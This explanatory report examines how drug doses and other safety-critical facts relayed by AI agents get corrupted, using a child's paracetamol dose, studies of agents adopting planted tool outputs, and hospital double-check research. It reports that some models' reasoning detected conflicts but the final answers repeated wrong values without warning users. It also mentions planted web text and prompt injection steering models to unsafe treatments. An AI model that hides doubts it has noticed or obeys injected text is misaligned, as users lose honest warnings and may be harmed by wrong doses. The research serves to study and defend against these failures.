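# Independent verification of safety-critical facts that AI agents relay to users

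## What happens when an AI agent passes on a dose, and what can corrupt it?

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that works through a request in several steps and uses other software to do so. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is and does?* defines agents similarly, as systems that sense and act on their surroundings with some autonomy and use tools to reach a goal. Some of the answers agents give are safety-critical, meaning that a person who acts on a wrong one can come to harm. Examples include how much paracetamol to give a feverish child, whether a sauce contains peanut, and what to do when a toddler has swallowed a cleaning product. Independent verification means comparing such a fact, before anyone acts on it, with evidence that the original error could not have affected. Hospitals have long done this with drug doses by asking a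 second nurse or a pharmacist to check them.

The language model at the centre of an agent cannot directly access the web or a patient's file. According to *How tool use works*, a developer guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, the model writes a structured request, such as a search query, and other software, called the tool, carries it out. The result, called the tool return, is then added to the text the model is working from. A tool may be a search engine, a drug database, a patient-record system, a calculator or a second AI model. When a tool fetches documents or records, engineers call the process retrieval. An agent can use tools many times before it writes an answer.

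The model receives only a description of the tool and whatever the tool sends back. If a record system returns a weight of 26 kg, the model has no information about the scale, the nurse or the form behind that number. Outright failures are easier to handle than wrong values. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains that developers can mark a failed call with an error flag, and the agent can then tell the user that the lookup did not work. A wrong value arrives without a flag and in the same format as a correct one.

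### One child's dose, and two faults

Suppose a child weighs 26 lb, which is 11.8 kg, and has a fever. A parent asks an agent how much liquid paracetamol (acetaminophen, in American usage) to give. The agent takes the weight from a health record and searches for the dose. SESLHD's *Medicine Guideline for the Safe Use of Paracetamol* (2024), written for public hospitals in south-eastern Sydney, sets an oral dose of 15 mg per kilogram, every four to six hours, for children from three months to 11 years. The common liquid contains 160 mg in 5 mL, or 32 mg/mL, so the sum is short:

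15 mg/kg × 11.8 kg = 177 mg

177 mg ÷ 32 mg/mL = 5.5 mL

The official American label gives a slightly lower dose. The Children's Tylenol label, reproduced in NDC List's *Childrens Tylenol Suspension*, lists 5 mL (160 mg) for a child of 24 to 35 lb, which is 13.6 mg/kg for this child. MedlinePlus' *Acetaminophen dosing for children*, a US government page, also lists 5 mL but allows at most four doses in 24 hours, while the label allows five. Sound references can therefore differ in details, and a check that required an exact match would reject good answers. This example illustrates how errors travel and is not dosing advice. A parent should follow the label on their bottle and ask a pharmacist or doctor when in doubt.

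Fault A is in the record. Someone weighed the child in pounds and typed 26 into a field for kilograms. The agent's arithmetic is right, but the result, 15 × 26 = 390 mg (about 12 mL of liquid), is 2.2 times the correct dose. An agent that used the MedlinePlus table instead of the formula would use the row for 21.5 to 26.5 kg and answer 10 mL, twice the listed dose for this child.

Confusion between pounds and kilograms is a familiar error in hospitals. ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, cites an analysis of 479 weight-related events reported in Pennsylvania between 2004 and 2008, in which this was the most frequent type, at 27%. About two thirds of the events reached a patient, but only 1.3% did enough harm to require extra treatment. ECRI also points out that a wrong weight can remain in the record for a patient's whole stay unless someone weighs the patient again, and that dose-calculating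 software will keep using it.

Fault B comes from something the agent hasn't looked up, which is the strength of the medicine in the family's cupboard. The weight is right, and 5.5 mL is the right volume of the common liquid, but the family's bottle holds an older product with 100 mg per mL. From that bottle, 5.5 mL delivers about 550 mg, roughly three times the intended dose. The correct volume would have been 1.8 mL.

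Such bottles were common until recently. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Questions and Answers*, infants' liquid used to come only as 80 mg per 0.8 mL (100 mg/mL) or 80 mg/mL, while the liquid for older children contained 160 mg per 5 mL. In 2011 many manufacturers voluntarily switched the infants' product to the weaker children's strength because of reports of overdoses from confusion between the strengths. Shops sold both versions for a while, and an FDA safety notice (2011) pictured two boxes marked "New", only one of which held the new strength. In *Over-the-Counter Pediatric Oral Liquid Drug Products Containing Acetaminophen* (2015), the FDA linked medication errors with children's liquid products to severe liver damage and deaths.

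The American Academy of Pediatrics (2021), in *Acetaminophen Dosing Tables for Fever and Pain in Children*, states that infant drops are no longer available, which is true in the United States. In Australia, Healthdirect's *Panadol Children's Drops 1 Month to 2 Years* still lists a 100 mg/mL liquid, available from pharmacies without a prescription. An agent could therefore cause fault B today by using an American page to answer an Australian parent, even without a forgotten bottle.

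Repeated doses make both faults worse. The Sydney guideline limits a child to 60 mg/kg a day, or 90 mg/kg a day for no more than the first 48 hours. Four doses a day would total 132 mg/kg under fault A and 186 mg/kg under fault B. If both faults occurred together, a single dose would contain about 1.2 g, nearly seven times the right amount. bpacnz, a New Zealand publisher of guidance for prescribers, says paracetamol dosing errors are the country's leading cause of acute liver failure in children.

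### The ways an input goes wrong

Corruption is any change or fault, accidental or deliberate, that makes an agent's input wrong. It can happen at any point between the original source and the spoonful of medicine.

A source can become outdated. A dosing table from UH Rainbow Pediatric Primary Care, an American children's practice, was accurate when written but still describes the 2011 change of strength as under way, with both products on the shelves. In a December consumer notice, the FDA (2011) told parents not to rely on doses from the internet, old dosing charts or relatives, and a web-searching agent draws on the first two.

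A model given updated guidance may still fail to apply it fully. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models old recommendations along with evidence from the guidelines that had revised them. The test covered 1,709 revisions, 152 of them to doses or schedules. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of cases but fully updated its recommendation in only 77.9%. Many of the shortfalls were small omissions. But two clinicians reviewed a sample of a much smaller model's answers that was chosen to contain many failures, and they judged 61 of the 144 incompletely updated answers to be clinically wrong.

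The agent can then misread the dose. A lost decimal point turns 5.5 into 55. A value can also come from the wrong place on the page, as happened with the prescription-reading software in *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (2026). One prescription listed atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug, once a day. The software changed this to twice a day because its search for a number covered 50 characters on either side and reached the next medicine's line. In that configuration, the software made five dosing errors on correctly named medicines. All five came from this step, which was meant to anchor the numbers in the prescription's text, and none came from the language model. Opening the wrong patient's record is the same fault on a larger scale, and it is harder to notice because every value in the file is correct for the other patient.

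Mistaken units can cause errors even when the digits are correct. *From Scores to Steps*, a 2025 paper on medical calculation by language models, gives the example of a model that enters a creatinine result, a blood marker of kidney function, of 134 micromoles per litre into a formula that expects milligrams per decilitre. The input is then about 88 times too large. The Sydney guideline warns against confusing milligrams with millilitres for intravenous paracetamol, which contains 10 mg/mL, because this causes a tenfold error.

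A calculator can return a wrong dose even when its inputs are correct. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) describes a model that correctly extracted a dose of 162.935 mg of oral hydrocortisone, a steroid, for conversion into oral dexamethasone, a stronger one. The answer should have been 6.029 mg, but the conversion tool got it wrong because of a fault in its rules.

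A tool's result may also be true but incomplete. A search extract may include "every four hours" but stop before the daily maximum. The search loop can also stop early, because Anthropic caps the number of rounds its own servers will run. At the cap, the response comes back marked as paused, and an application that ignored the marker could show the user an unfinished answer.

An attacker may corrupt a dose deliberately, either by hiding instructions to the agent in a web page, a technique known as prompt injection, or by changing the number itself. A false number is easy to make convincing. For the experiments in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite genuine search results so that a false value fitted naturally into the surrounding sentences.

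Finally, the number may have no source. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a hallucination as a response that appears convincing but is factually incorrect. Its list of medical hallucinations includes the right treatment at the wrong dose, frequency or time.

The table shows examples of these faults for the 26 lb child, whose correct dose is 177 mg. The sibling's weight, the planted figure and the invented volume are hypothetical.

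| Fault | What the answer rests on | What the child gets |
|---|---|---|
| Stale page | 1.8 mL, from a chart for the old 100 mg/mL drops | About 58 mg of today's liquid, a third of the dose |
| Misread decimal | 55 mL in place of 5.5 mL | 1,760 mg, ten times too much |
| Mixed units (fault A) | 26 kg in place of 26 lb | 390 mg, 2.2 times too much |
| Wrong line | The guideline's 20 mg/kg starting dose for surgery or acute injury | 236 mg, 1.3 times too much |
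| Wrong patient's record | An older sibling's weight, 20 kg | 300 mg, 1.7 times too much |
| Partial return | "Every four hours", without the daily limit | The right dose, but six times a day |
| Planted text | 25 mg/kg, inserted into a web page | 295 mg, 1.7 times too much |
| Invention | 10 mL, with no source | 320 mg, 1.8 times too much |
| Different bottle (fault B) | 5.5 mL, correct for another product | 550 mg, 3.1 times too much |

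Even when an AI agent gives the correct dose, it can still be measured wrongly. In *Children's Panadol Baby Drops syringe*, Australia's medicines regulator, the TGA, warned that some syringes supplied with the drops had markings in the wrong place, which could lead to accidental overdoses.

### How hospitals name these errors

Hospital researchers divide the handling of a dose into stages. A clinician prescribes the drug and the amount, someone transcribes the order into a chart or pharmacy system, a pharmacist dispenses the medicine, and a nurse administers it. A medication administration error is a dose given in a way that departs from the order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. Most errors injure nobody, so researchers also count potential adverse drug events, which are errors that could have injured a patient but did not, either because someone caught them in time or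 by luck.

High-alert medicines are those with a higher risk of causing serious harm when used in error. ECRI's examples include insulin and anticoagulants, which slow blood clotting. The Sydney hospitals use a similar label for paracetamol, "high-risk medicine", and require a second person to check every dose for a child.

The stage at which an error begins determines which checks can catch it. In a hospital, fault A would begin as a mistake in recording the weight and carry over into the order. A nurse who drew up 390 mg would be following the order, and a colleague who compared the syringe with the order would find that they matched. In fault B, the order is right but the product is wrong, so reading the strength on the bottle reveals the error.

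An agent that answers a parent at home folds several of these stages into one. It selects the dose and copies the numbers, and the parent does the rest, with no pharmacist or second nurse in between. (An AI system that renews prescriptions, as in a pilot in Utah, takes over part of the prescribing stage itself.)

### Why a plausible number is hard to doubt

A wrong number is much harder to notice than an odd sentence, which clashes with its neighbours, has the wrong tone or makes a claim that a reader can recognise as silly. "Give 5.5 mL" and "give 12 mL" are equally fluent, and 390 mg is a good dose for a child of 26 kg, though not for this child. Comparing the weight with the child's age would expose the error, because on the Tylenol label 26 kg falls in the row for ages six to eight and this child's true weight in the row for ages two to three. ECRI notes that some hospital record systems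 raise an alert when weight and age don't match, while others have no such alert or leave it optional.

Software has the same weakness. Yang and colleagues found that agents searching the web repeated 68.0% of wrong values that resembled the truth, compared with 12.6% of values unrelated to the question. In an example from Farrow and colleagues, an AI grader using a list of marking criteria gave indistinguishable scores to a medical answer and a version of it with a hundredfold dose error. The altered answer still earned credit for everything else in it, which was sound. Such lists worked best when a criterion named the exact fact to check, and they tended to miss errors their writers had not foreseen.

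Errors in facts other than doses can be just as hard to spot. MedlinePlus lists 1-800-222-1222, the American poison control line, for parents who suspect an overdose. In Australia, the TGA's number for the same emergency is 131126. A frightened parent could not tell from the digits that an agent had supplied the wrong country's number.

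## How often do agents repeat a wrong value that their inputs give them?

AI agents often repeat a plausible wrong value that a tool returns. Yang and colleagues tested 14 models with three kinds of tool and found that, with each kind, agents passed on more than a third of such values on average. The questions covered general knowledge, document summaries and arithmetic, so the findings apply to drug doses only by analogy. The main studies with medical text found similar failures, but they used older models and put the false details in the prompt instead of a tool's output. The failure rates in those studies depended heavily on the model and on the wording of the false claim.

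### How the researchers corrupted the tools

For web search, the agents answered 418 factual questions and could run several searches for each. The search results were rewritten, as described earlier, to support a wrong answer chosen in advance. An agent looking for the current German chancellor might find pages naming Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. The researchers also tried nonsensical answers, such as "11", and invented ones, such as "Teslan Fengrave".

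The second tool was a sub-agent, another AI model that reads a document and reports back. It returned five-sentence summaries of research papers and nineteenth-century novels. In each summary, the researchers had either replaced a main claim with a false one or added a false claim.

The third tool, a code executor, runs short programs that the agent writes. Agents used it to solve 300 arithmetic problems. The researchers multiplied or divided every number the tool printed by a factor fixed for each problem. The smaller errors changed a result by a factor of up to two, and the larger ones changed it by a factor of up to about a hundred. Half of the altered results also had the wrong sign.

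Yang and colleagues then calculated two rates. The adoption rate is the share of cases in which the agent gave the planted value as its answer. The override rate is the same share, but only for questions that the model had answered correctly in at least two of three attempts without the tool. A rule-based program graded the arithmetic, and a language model graded the other answers. The language model agreed with human reviewers on 98.5% of 200 search cases and 94.4% of 126 summary cases.

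The override rate is the fairer test of judgement, because agents use search when their own knowledge may be missing or out of date. Both rates matter for the feverish child. Training can't supply the child's weight, so a model has little basis for rejecting a wrong entry in the record. But the usual dose of paracetamol per kilogram is widely available, and a model that repeats a planted 25 mg/kg may be discarding a figure it could have supplied itself.

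### Results by model

The table gives the results for plausible errors, which are believable wrong answers in search, replaced claims in summaries, and the smaller errors in arithmetic. Each cell shows the adoption rate, then the override rate, as percentages.

| Model | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 75.7 / 66.4 | 38.6 / 21.4 | 37.9 / 34.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Think | 57.7 / 44.1 | 35.5 / 22.7 | 19.2 / 17.0 |
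| Qwen3-30B | 81.9 / 75.2 | 42.2 / 21.5 | 52.2 / 52.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-Think | 63.1 / 38.5 | 32.5 / 24.0 | 39.4 / 37.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 41.1 / 21.3 | 36.4 / 23.4 | 8.3 / 7.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44.0 / 30.0 | 45.4 / 30.2 | 23.8 / 20.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.0 / 48.6 | 22.5 / 14.1 | 20.4 / 14.9 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 78.9 / 69.8 | 61.4 / 49.0 | 21.0 / 14.9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 72.0 / 66.0 | 23.9 / 19.1 | 48.8 / 49.1 |
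| GPT-5.4 nano | 83.4 / 76.4 | 40.5 / 31.3 | 60.4 / 60.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 77.2 / 69.6 | 28.6 / 14.4 | 58.0 / 59.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 81.4 / 74.9 | 54.9 / 33.0 | 54.6 / 55.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 61.4 / 49.5 | 49.0 / 33.8 | 48.4 / 42.8 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.7 / 59.1 | 49.9 / 37.3 | 4.9 / 4.7 |
| Mean | 68.0 / 56.4 | 40.1 / 26.8 | 35.5 / 33.5 |

No model did well with all three tools. Muse Glimmer almost never accepted a wrong calculation but repeated two thirds of the false search answers. GPT-OSS-120B solved 89.3% of the arithmetic problems unaided, yet gave the altered result on 59.2% of those it could solve. Larger models usually resisted wrong values better than smaller ones from the same family, though not with every tool.

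Agents adopted less believable errors less often. On average, they adopted 36.9% of invented search answers, 27.3% of false claims added to a summary and 24.5% of the larger arithmetic errors. The 2.2-fold overdose from mixing up pounds and kilograms would be at the bottom of the range for those larger errors, and a slipped decimal point would also fall within it.

Most of these 14 models are lighter or openly downloadable. The researchers also gave 90 of the search questions to four stronger models. GPT-5.4 adopted 52.0% of the plausible errors, Claude Sonnet 5 59.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 49.2% and Grok 4.6 48.9%. Their override rates ranged from 33.3% to 40.0%. With so few questions, the differences among the four could easily be due to chance. Newer versions of all four are now in use, and how they would score is unknown.

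### Which results come closest to a dose question

Models adopted planted values from search results even for well-established facts. The adoption rate was 59.7% for facts that never change and 76.6% for fast-changing ones, perhaps because the models knew the stable facts better. When a model did know the answer, it still switched to the planted value in just over half of cases, regardless of the type of fact. For example, all 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after reading the altered results.

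The average for arithmetic probably understates the risk for doses, because it includes results with the wrong sign, and a dose is never negative. Agents repeated only 14.7% of the wrong-sign results, compared with 56.3% of the errors that kept the right sign. Among the errors with the right sign, agents repeated 20.5% in addition problems and 64.4% in multiplication problems, which are closer to dose calculations. Agents did better on mathematical word problems, which look more like a parent's question. Seven models adopted 21.5% of the wrong results there, ranging from 1.7% for Gemma 4 12B to 36.4% for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

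Working out a dose usually takes a lookup followed by a calculation. Yang and colleagues gave six models 54 problems with similar steps, in which they had to find a fact, convert it to a number and calculate with it. The models got more than 98% right when the tools worked correctly. When both tools returned errors, accuracy fell to 26.2% if a sub-agent supplied the fact and 19.8% if web search did.

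The rate was highest when models relied on a sub-agent to read for them. Seven models answered multiple-choice questions about long documents that only the sub-agent could see, and they followed a false statement in its report 94.7% of the time. An agent that has a second model read a dosing guideline, but doesn't open it itself, is in much the same position.

Searching again seldom helped in the search test, because the researchers altered the results of each new search and removed the correct answer. On the open web, a second query might well find an accurate page. Rechecking a wrong weight in a health record is more like the test, since an agent that reopens the file will find the same 26 kg.

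Whether a wrong number came from a tool or the user also made a difference. Six models adopted 40.2% of the altered arithmetic results when these came from the code executor, but only 1.8% when the user's message contained the same wrong numbers. The comparison is imperfect because the prompt for the executor also told the agent to use the tool. However, models adopted false search results at least as often when a user pasted them in as when the search tool returned them.

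### Missing a conflict, and keeping quiet about one

An agent that repeats a wrong value may have missed the error, or it may have detected a conflict and repeated the value anyway without telling the user. The final answer looks the same in both cases, so Yang and colleagues examined the reasoning text that some models produce before they answer.

Qwen3-30B-Think adopted a plausible wrong answer in 731 search runs. Its reasoning mentioned a conflict in 365 of them and contained the correct answer in 129, but only one of the 731 final answers included a warning to the user. In arithmetic, the larger Qwen3-235B-Think adopted 173 wrong results. Its reasoning mentioned a problem in 166 cases and contained the right number in 111, but only 12 answers included a warning. The count of 166 is somewhat inflated because it includes remarks about rounding or formatting, so the 111 cases containing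 the right number are stronger evidence that the model noticed the error.

The results for the GPT models look different. Where GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning was readable, it mentioned a conflict in 14.6% of search cases and 4.1% of arithmetic cases. The model may have missed most of the errors. However, OpenAI and Google release only summaries of their models' reasoning, and a summary can leave out a doubt. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, only 43 of 519 search runs had readable summaries. Of these, 27 mentioned a conflict, but none of the 43 answers warned the user.

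Other signs suggest that models detect some wrong values without reporting them. Nearly every model ran more calculations when the code executor returned wrong numbers. In three models, simple classifiers trained on internal activity just after an arithmetic result came back also separated sound results from altered ones almost perfectly, even though the models had accepted all of them.

Across search and arithmetic, 4.2% of the answers that repeated a planted value included a warning. Most of these warnings came from Muse Glimmer, which included one in 53.3% of the search answers where it repeated a planted value. Without Muse Glimmer, the overall rate drops to 1.5%. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave a warning about one time in ten. The standard prompt asked for a short final answer and did not mention warnings, which may have discouraged them. A tendency to please the user may also have contributed.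 Mass General Brigham's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts* reports that three GPT and two Llama models tended to put helpfulness ahead of critical thinking when tested with simple drug-safety queries.

The two failures need different remedies. Requiring an agent to report its doubts can work only if the agent has doubts. If it has noticed nothing wrong, the conflicting information has to come from outside, for instance from a reference source or a separate checker.

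### How much prompts, labels and training helped

Yang and colleagues added one of three instructions to the prompts of six models. The table shows how often, on average, the models adopted plausible errors, with their accuracy on correct tool outputs in brackets, both in per cent.

| Added instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 (94.2) | 39.0 (68.1) | 40.2 (99.8) |
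| Compare the return with what you already know | 67.6 (90.9) | 29.3 (63.7) | 31.2 (100.0) |
| If there is a conflict, make one different check | 70.0 (94.2) | 35.2 (69.9) | 30.4 (99.9) |
| If there is a conflict, explain it to the user | 72.0 (93.3) | 38.0 (66.4) | 38.6 (99.9) |

Asking for a comparison reduced adoption most in search and summaries, but it also led agents to reject good information. Qwen3-30B's accuracy with sound search results fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. The researchers prefer the instruction to make a different check, which barely reduced accuracy. Its benefit varied widely. GPT-5.4 nano's adoption of wrong calculations fell from 60.4% to 31.3%, but its adoption of false search answers did not fall. The instruction also applies only once the agent has found a conflict, so it doesn't help with errors the agent misses. In search, the follow-up query usually returned altered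 results too.

Even with the best of these prompts, agents repeated about two thirds of the false search answers. The instruction to explain conflicts had the smallest effect on adoption. It is mainly meant to produce warnings, but the published results for it cover only adoption and accuracy.

Labelling every search result as low in reliability reduced adoption a little, from 75.4% to 70.3%, when the researchers told the models to take the label into account. With a high-reliability label, adoption was 74.9%. It was nearly the same for results labelled Wikipedia (72.4%) and Reddit (72.0%). Without the instruction, none of the labels had a statistically significant average effect.

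Further training did not solve the problem either. The most consistent method taught three models to prefer answers that resisted a false return, and its largest gain was 4.7 percentage points. Training on worked examples made GPT-OSS-20B about ten points worse. The researchers also adjusted the models' internal activity during arithmetic tasks. A weak adjustment reduced Qwen3-30B's adoption of false returns from 58% to 45%. A strong one reduced it to 3%, but also cut the model's accuracy with correct returns from 100% to 10%.

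### False details in medical text

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable...*, wrote 300 short patient cases, each containing one invented laboratory test, physical or X-ray sign, or disease. They gave the cases to six models and counted a failure whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail as if it were real.

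With standard settings, the six models failed in 66% of cases on average. A prompt designed to reduce such errors lowered this to 44%. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes the prompt as a single line reminding the model that the information might be inaccurate. The failure rate of GPT-4o, the best of the six, fell from 53% to 23%. Medical Economics (2025) gives a rate of up to 83% without safeguards. Setting the models' randomness to zero made no significant difference, which suggests that the errors are not just due to chance.

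The reminder worked much better than the prompts for tool-using agents, possibly because the tasks differed. In this test, a model can avoid the error by saying that it doesn't recognise a term. Yang and colleagues asked for a definite answer, and in their search test nearly everything the agent found supported the wrong one.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models are not necessarily safer. Respan, an AI software vendor, describes a 2026 follow-up in which GPT-5 failed the same test in 65% of cases. Reminders still seem to help. Nordqvist (2026), in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*, reports that brief safety reminders cut potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1% in a test of 20 models, and all but one improved.

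Deliberate attacks are also a danger. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) found that planted instructions could lead commercial models to recommend unsafe treatments (*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*). Milton identifies the chatbots as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in *AI chatbot health advice is vulnerable to deliberately malicious prompts*.

### Why the form of the text mattered

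Several of the researchers behind the 300 invented details went on to compare different kinds of medical text, in a study that appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* sets out the design. Doctors inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of real hospital discharge notes. They also collected 140 health myths from public forums and checked a set of simulated cases. The researchers then ran 20 models on these texts, using more than 3.4 million prompts. (Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* mentions nine models and a million prompts, but other accounts of the paper agree on the larger numbers.)

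Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that the models accepted 46.1% of the false recommendations in discharge notes and 8.9% of the myths from Reddit. The basic prompt asked the models to identify incorrect or fabricated medical information, so accepting a false claim was a worse failure than repeating one in passing.

Style cannot explain all of that gap, because the claims themselves differed. One of the forum myths involved rectal garlic, which is surely easier to recognise as false than an inserted recommendation that patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus drink cold milk. Better evidence comes from prompts that kept the claim the same and changed how it was introduced. Acceptance rose when the prompt attributed the claim to an experienced senior clinician, and fell by almost 20 percentage points when it presented the claim as something many people support. Eyal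 Klang, one of the senior authors, told Mount Sinai that current systems can treat confident medical language as true by default.

The 20 models included GPT-4o, versions of Llama 3 and Gemma, and several built for medicine. GPT-4o was the most robust and accepted 10.6% of the false claims overall, while the small Gemma 3 4B accepted more than 60%. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) averaged above 45%, and those with more than 30 billion were usually below 25%. Medical training did not guarantee better results. One medical model, MediPhi, accepted 0% of the false claims, but only because it refused to answer almost everything.

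HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation* describes two Cambridge psychologists' proposal to train models on false health claims so that the models learn to recognise such claims. Training against false search returns has produced weak results, which is a reason for caution, although the proposed method would be different.

A biased source may sway a model's answers even when it is clearly labelled. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports on a test of 12 models with 33 cases written by physicians. Adding a clearly labelled drug advertisement raised the share of answers that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%.

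People may also be swayed by professional wording. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* argues that readers of AI-written health advice tend to judge it by its clinical language instead of its content. If so, a false recommendation copied from a discharge note could still seem authoritative to the patient.

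## Does a second person's check reduce medication errors?

Hospital studies are mixed on whether a second person's check prevents medication errors. In the best experiment so far, a randomised simulation published in March 2026, pairs of nurses who checked independently found 77.7% of planted errors, compared with 66.3% for nurses who checked alone, but only experienced nurses benefited. On real wards, nurses rarely check independently, and researchers have found little evidence that required double checks prevent errors.

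### Independent and primed checks

A double check is independent when each person verifies the dose without knowing what the other found, and primed when the second person already knows what to expect. *Independent Double Checks*, a 2019 article from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US organisation that collects reports of medication errors, gives examples of both. In an independent check of chemotherapy, a pharmacist calculates the dose, fills the syringe and compares it with the order. A nurse then repeats the calculation from the order and compares the answer with the syringe. In a primed check, a nurse holds up a syringe and a vial and asks a colleague to confirm that the syringe holds 5 units of insulin. The colleague now expects to see 5 units and is more likely to see them, a tendency known as confirmation bias.

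Hospitals use "double check" for both procedures and for several others. Pfeiffer (2020) describes nurses who read the prescription and the label aloud to each other, and mentions proposals for a double check by one person. ISMP cites a 2016 study in which only a quarter of practitioners thought independence was essential, and three quarters preferred to check together. In one English review, most NHS hospital policies neither stressed nor explained independence. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* points out that a record of a completed double check does not show that the check was independent.

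A checker who works independently of the first nurse can also repeat the nurse's error if both rely on the same source. In fault A, where the record gives the 26 lb child's weight as 26 kg, a checker who independently repeated the calculation from the record would get the same 390 mg as the first nurse. The error would come to light only if somebody weighed the child again, or looked at the toddler and doubted that the child weighed 26 kg.

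### How much two checkers can catch between them

Let m1 and m2 be the two checkers' miss rates, and suppose that the error stops if either of them notices it. The chance that both miss it is

P(both miss) = m1·m2 + ρ·√(m1(1 − m1)·m2(1 − m2))

If the two sets of misses were unrelated, the probability that both checks miss an error would be m1·m2. The second term corrects for any correlation between the misses. A miss is a yes-or-no event, so if its probability is m, its standard deviation is √(m(1 − m)). Multiplying the two standard deviations by the correlation, ρ (rho), gives the covariance, which is the difference between the joint probability and m1·m2.

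*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) gives an example in which checkers' errors are uncorrelated. If one person catches 70% of faults, two equally skilled checkers will catch 91%, and three will catch 97.3%.

When both checkers have the same miss rate m, the formula reduces to m² + ρ(m − m²). At ρ = 1 this equals m, the miss rate of one person, so the second check catches no additional errors. Between 0 and 1, ρ is the share of the gain from an independent second check that the pair loses. For two checkers who each miss 30% of errors, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the pair's detection rate from 91% to 80.5%, halfway to the 70% that each detects alone. When the miss rates differ, ρ cannot reach 1. In the worst case, the weaker checker misses everything the better one misses, and the pair does no better than the better checker alone.

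Two checkers' misses can be correlated even if neither influences the other, because some errors are hard for everyone to catch. Suppose everybody catches the obvious half of all errors, while each checker misses 60% of the other half. Each checker then misses 30% of all errors. Of the hard errors, 36% (0.6 × 0.6) get past both checkers, which is 18% of all errors. That is twice the 9% (0.3 × 0.3) expected if their misses were uncorrelated, and the correlation is 0.43.

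ISMP reports that independent double checks have found up to 95% of errors, and calculates that they could reduce an error rate of 10% to 0.5%. The 95% comes from two pharmacy studies, one of dispensing errors and one that planted mistakes in medication carts and sample orders. An anaesthesia study in ISMP's table found a rate of 58%. High detection rates from favourable settings call for caution, because a rate measured on one mix of errors will not apply to a ward where more of the errors are hard to see. A detection rate for double checks also doesn't show how much the second person added.

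### Errors that mislead both people

ISMP distinguishes between endogenous and exogenous errors. An endogenous error arises within a person, through a random lapse such as a miscalculation. A second person doing the same sum will rarely make the same mistake, so an independent check should usually catch it. An exogenous error arises from the surroundings, such as a badly designed label, a complicated task or unclear information. The conditions that misled the first person are usually still present for the second, and ISMP warns that even independent checks are less successful against these errors. In the formula, endogenous errors push ρ towards 0 and exogenous errors push it towards 1.

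Sources differ on which errors independent checks can reduce. In their systematic review of double checking, Koyama and colleagues suggest that these checks may also reduce exogenous errors, such as those caused by illegible text. That seems plausible for a scrawled digit, which two people might read differently, but less so for a clearly printed wrong number.

An endogenous error can also become exogenous once it is recorded. Whoever typed the child's 26 lb into a field for kilograms made an endogenous slip, and a colleague repeating the weighing at that moment would probably have caught it. Once the figure is in the record, the error is exogenous for everyone who reads it, from the prescriber to the second nurse. The same applies to an AI agent that retrieves the record and to any second agent that retrieves the same record.

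Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Checks Don’t Do It Again* (2024) describes an insulin error. A physician ordered 100 units for a patient whose usual dose was 10. The nurse scanned the medicine and the patient's wristband, and the computer confirmed the patient, drug, dose and route because they all matched the order. After giving the injection, the nurse began to doubt the dose. A blood test showed low blood sugar, and the outpatient records confirmed that the usual dose was 10 units. A second nurse who compared the syringe with the order would have found nothing wrong.

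For this reason ISMP wants checkers not only to match the medicine to the order but also to ask whether the drug fits the patient's diagnosis and whether the dose suits the patient's age, weight and test results. When it explains why double checks fail, it mostly describes checkers who don't do this. They work from habit, stop looking once the first details seem right, defer to a senior colleague, or assume that someone else will catch any mistake.

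### What the studies up to 2018 found

In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), Koyama and colleagues found insufficient evidence that double checks lead to fewer errors or less harm than single checks. They searched for studies published up to October 2018, and 13 met their criteria. Six measured only how often nurses followed the double-checking policy, and the other seven compared errors.

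The table gives odds ratios for two of them. An odds ratio below 1 means errors were less likely with a double check. The range in brackets is the 95% confidence interval, and if it includes 1, chance could explain the difference.

| Setting and year | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Geriatric wards, Australia, 1992 | Randomised crossover, 129,234 doses | 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with two nurses, 2.98 with one |
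| Teaching hospital, Australia, 2002 | Before and after a policy change | Four or five reported errors in seven months under either policy |
| Adult wards, Finland, 2015 | Direct observation, 1,058 doses | Odds ratio 0.44 (0.27–0.72) |
| Insulin injections, US, 2016 | Randomised units, 5,238 injections | Odds ratio 0.85 (0.59–1.21) |
| Rural hospitals, US, 2016 | Direct observation, 6,497 doses | 9 of 10 errors reached patients despite double checks, 16 of 23 with single checks |
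| Children's radiology, US, 2016 | Introduction of enforced double checks | Intercepted errors fell from four a month to one |
| Simulated patient, US, 2018 | 43 randomised pairs of nurses | Wrong dose noticed by 33% with a double check, 9% with a single check; wrong vial by 100% and 54% |

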